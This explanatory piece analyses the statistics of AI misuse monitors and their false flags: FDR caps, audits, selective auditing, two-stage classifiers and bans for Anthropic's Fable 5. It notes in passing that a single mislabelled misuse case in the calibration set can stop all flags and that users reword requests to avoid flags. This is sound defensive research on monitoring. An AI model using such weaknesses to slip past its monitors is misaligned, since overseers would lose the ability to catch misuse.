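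Even a small error rate matters when misuse is rare. In a public contest to break its first classifiers, Anthropic found that rerunning its automated grader would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. The grader judged whether attacks had succeeded, not whether flags were right. But the same error rate would produce 2,600 wrong labels in a million exchanges containing 100 cases of misuse.

Anthropic also asks users to report mistakes, but it learns only of the false flags that people notice and bother to report. Fable 5's safeguards for some requests about developing language models were at first invisible to users. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Users can contest visible flags more easily, but they also reword their requests in response, which changes the traffic.

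Labelling errors in the calibration set affect the guarantee itself:

| Error | Effect on BH |
|---|---|
| Misuse labelled as benign | The cap holds, but the monitor catches less |
| Suspicious-looking benign cases labelled as misuse | FDR can exceed the cap |
| All unflagged traffic assumed benign, with flagged cases left out | FDR can exceed the cap |

In the version of the running example with 125,000 calibration cases, 80 misuse cases outscore every benign exchange. If the operator starts from a sample of ordinary traffic, it will contain about ten misuse cases that score this high. A grader with a 10% chance of missing each one has a 65% chance of leaving at least one in the calibration set. One is usually enough to stop all flags, as with deliberate poisoning.

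Suppose the grader finds all the misuse but also mistakes half of the highest-scoring benign cases for misuse. When the operator drops those benign cases from the calibration set, the average number of false flags per batch doubles from eight to 16, and the FDR rises to about 15% despite the 10% cap.

Calibrating on unflagged traffic as if it were all benign is worse, because the monitor has already removed the benign exchanges with the highest scores. The few misuse cases that remain matter little because their scores are low. If the operator calibrates on 125,000 exchanges that the original monitor let through, BH will flag nearly everything above the old threshold and some exchanges just below it. About 93% of these flags will be wrong, the same as without BH.

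### Checking a random sample of flags

The simplest alternative is to have reviewers check a random sample of flags. If 1% of all flags were false, the chance of finding no false flags in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that less than 1% of all flags are false. At five minutes a flag, the check takes 25 hours.

Reviewers can show that at most 10% of flags are false by checking a sample of 29, if all 29 are correct. With a sample of 300, they could find up to 21 false flags and still support that claim.

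An audit doesn't require a benign calibration set, assumptions about how the monitor works, or future traffic that resembles past traffic. It also measures the false-flag share of the actual flags, whereas BH caps the average share over hypothetical batches. But an audit needs correct labels, and the company must keep the flagged exchanges long enough to check them. Anthropic said it introduced 30-day data retention for Fable 5 partly to help find false positives.

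The result describes past flags, so it can be out of date by the time the reviewers finish. A monitor with 88 flags a day would take more than three days to produce a sample of 300. But reviewers could check all 88 of a day's flags in about seven hours. Unless they made mistakes, they would then know exactly what share of that day's flags were false, and they could reverse the wrong decisions.

Like the FDR, an audit of flags doesn't measure how much misuse the monitor misses. Checking unflagged exchanges is much less informative than checking flags. If a check of 300 unflagged exchanges found no misuse, the monitor could still have missed nearly 10,000 cases in a million exchanges.

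An operator who keeps adjusting the threshold until one passes an audit also loses the 95% confidence, because one bad threshold in 20 would pass by chance. Auditing a fresh sample after the last adjustment avoids this.

### Selective auditing

An operator can audit doubtful flags at a higher rate than the rest. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that attaches a confidence score to each decision. An auditor checks every decision below a confidence threshold and a random fraction of the rest, and corrects any errors. The aim is to limit the share of the system's errors that go unaudited.

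The threshold changes only when the auditor finds an error. Suppose the target is 10%, the auditor spot-checks 5% of confident decisions, and the step size is 0.01:

- An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, so the auditor checks more decisions.
- An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001.

The changes balance when 170 errors fall below the threshold for each one found in a spot check. If 5% of confident decisions are checked, each error found implies about 20 among those decisions, 19 of them unchecked. So 19 of every 190 errors, or 10%, are missed.

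Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected number of unaudited errors, divided by the expected number of errors, differs from the target by at most

(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check rate) ÷ expected number of errors

The result makes no assumptions about the data, so it holds even when traffic shifts or users are hostile. It also holds when the confidence scores are badly calibrated, although better scores reduce the number of audits needed. In one experiment, which screened for harmful requests to language models, the method controlled errors with substantially fewer audits than the baselines.

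For a misuse monitor, the decisions could be its flags and the errors its false flags. In the running example, 1,000 of the 1,080 flags are false. With a 10% target, the auditor would miss 100 of the false flags. Those would remain along with the 80 correct flags, so 56% of the remaining flags would be false. Lowering that share to 10% would require a target of about 0.9%, and the auditor would probably have to check most of the flags.

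The method also learns slowly when errors are rare. With the settings above, the limit comes within one percentage point of the target after 12,000 false flags. At a million exchanges a day, the original monitor would produce that many in 12 days, but a monitor with nine false flags a day would take more than three and a half years. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest a different error measure for such cases.

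### What a two-stage monitor would need

Many flags inside a monitor never reach a user. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a probe that needs little computing power screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. In the running example, that is 55,000 exchanges, at least 99.8% of them harmless. Escalating them uses more computing power but hardly bothers anyone, so an FDR guarantee should cover only the final decision.

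The operator can treat the two stages as one monitor. For escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. All other exchanges can share the lowest possible score. If every calibration case goes through the same process, conformal p-values and BH work as usual.

Alternatively, the operator can treat the probe as a filter, apply BH only to the exchanges it escalates, and calibrate on benign exchanges that the probe also escalated. With a 10% cap and 89 flags, the operator needs about 6,200 of these calibration cases, drawn from about 112,000 benign exchanges. The same applies to a first stage that selects exchanges by topic, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to OpenAI.

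Any change to the first stage also affects which cases are comparable. If the operator escalates less traffic at busy times to save computing power, calibration cases from quiet times will no longer match those escalated at busy times. Account information can cause the same problem. Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards, so each calibration case would need to include the signals its user had at the time.

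Live blocking can also distort calibration. When a classifier stops an answer halfway, the rest is never scored, so the highest recorded score may be too low. Using such a case for calibration later can push the FDR above the cap. A shadow deployment avoids this because every answer runs to the end.

The calibration set would also need frequent updates. Anthropic changed Fable's biology classifier in August 2026 and its cybersecurity safeguards in September. After each change like these, the operator has to rescore the old cases. If it deletes exchanges after 30 days, it can keep their old scores but cannot rescore them with a new classifier.

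### Fallbacks, blocks and bans

An FDR guarantee seems to offer little when a flag only triggers a fallback to a weaker model, because the user still gets an answer and is told that the weaker model wrote it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to falling back 5% of the time was using the weaker model all the time. He still wants Anthropic to cut the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%.

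A company may also have good reason to accept that most of its flags are false. If stopping one misuse case is worth 1,000 unnecessary fallbacks, a flag is worthwhile even when the exchange has a 99.9% chance of being benign. A 10% cap on the FDR would then prevent many useful flags. Users would learn more about how often the safeguards will interfere with their work from a published false-positive rate for each subject than from an FDR cap.

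A false flag does more harm when it leads to an outright block. Anthropic blocks suspected distillation on Opus 5 and 5.5 without offering another model's answer, and according to the outsider's test of Fable 5, one such error can halt a larger task shared among several AI agents. Blocks have to happen immediately, so they can't wait for BH to rank the day's exchanges. A fixed threshold with a limit on the false-positive rate, plus regular audits of the blocks, is easier to run than an online FDR rule and less likely to stop flagging altogether.

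Bans are the best fit for an FDR guarantee because they can usually wait until the end of the day, and a wrongly banned user has a strong interest in what share of bans are mistakes. The company would have to test accounts instead of messages. But if only a few dozen bans are proposed a day, reviewing each one is simpler and protects the individual user better. The guarantee becomes more useful when there are too many proposed bans to review and misuse is common enough for BH to work, which is more likely with spam or fraud than with attempts to build a biological weapon.
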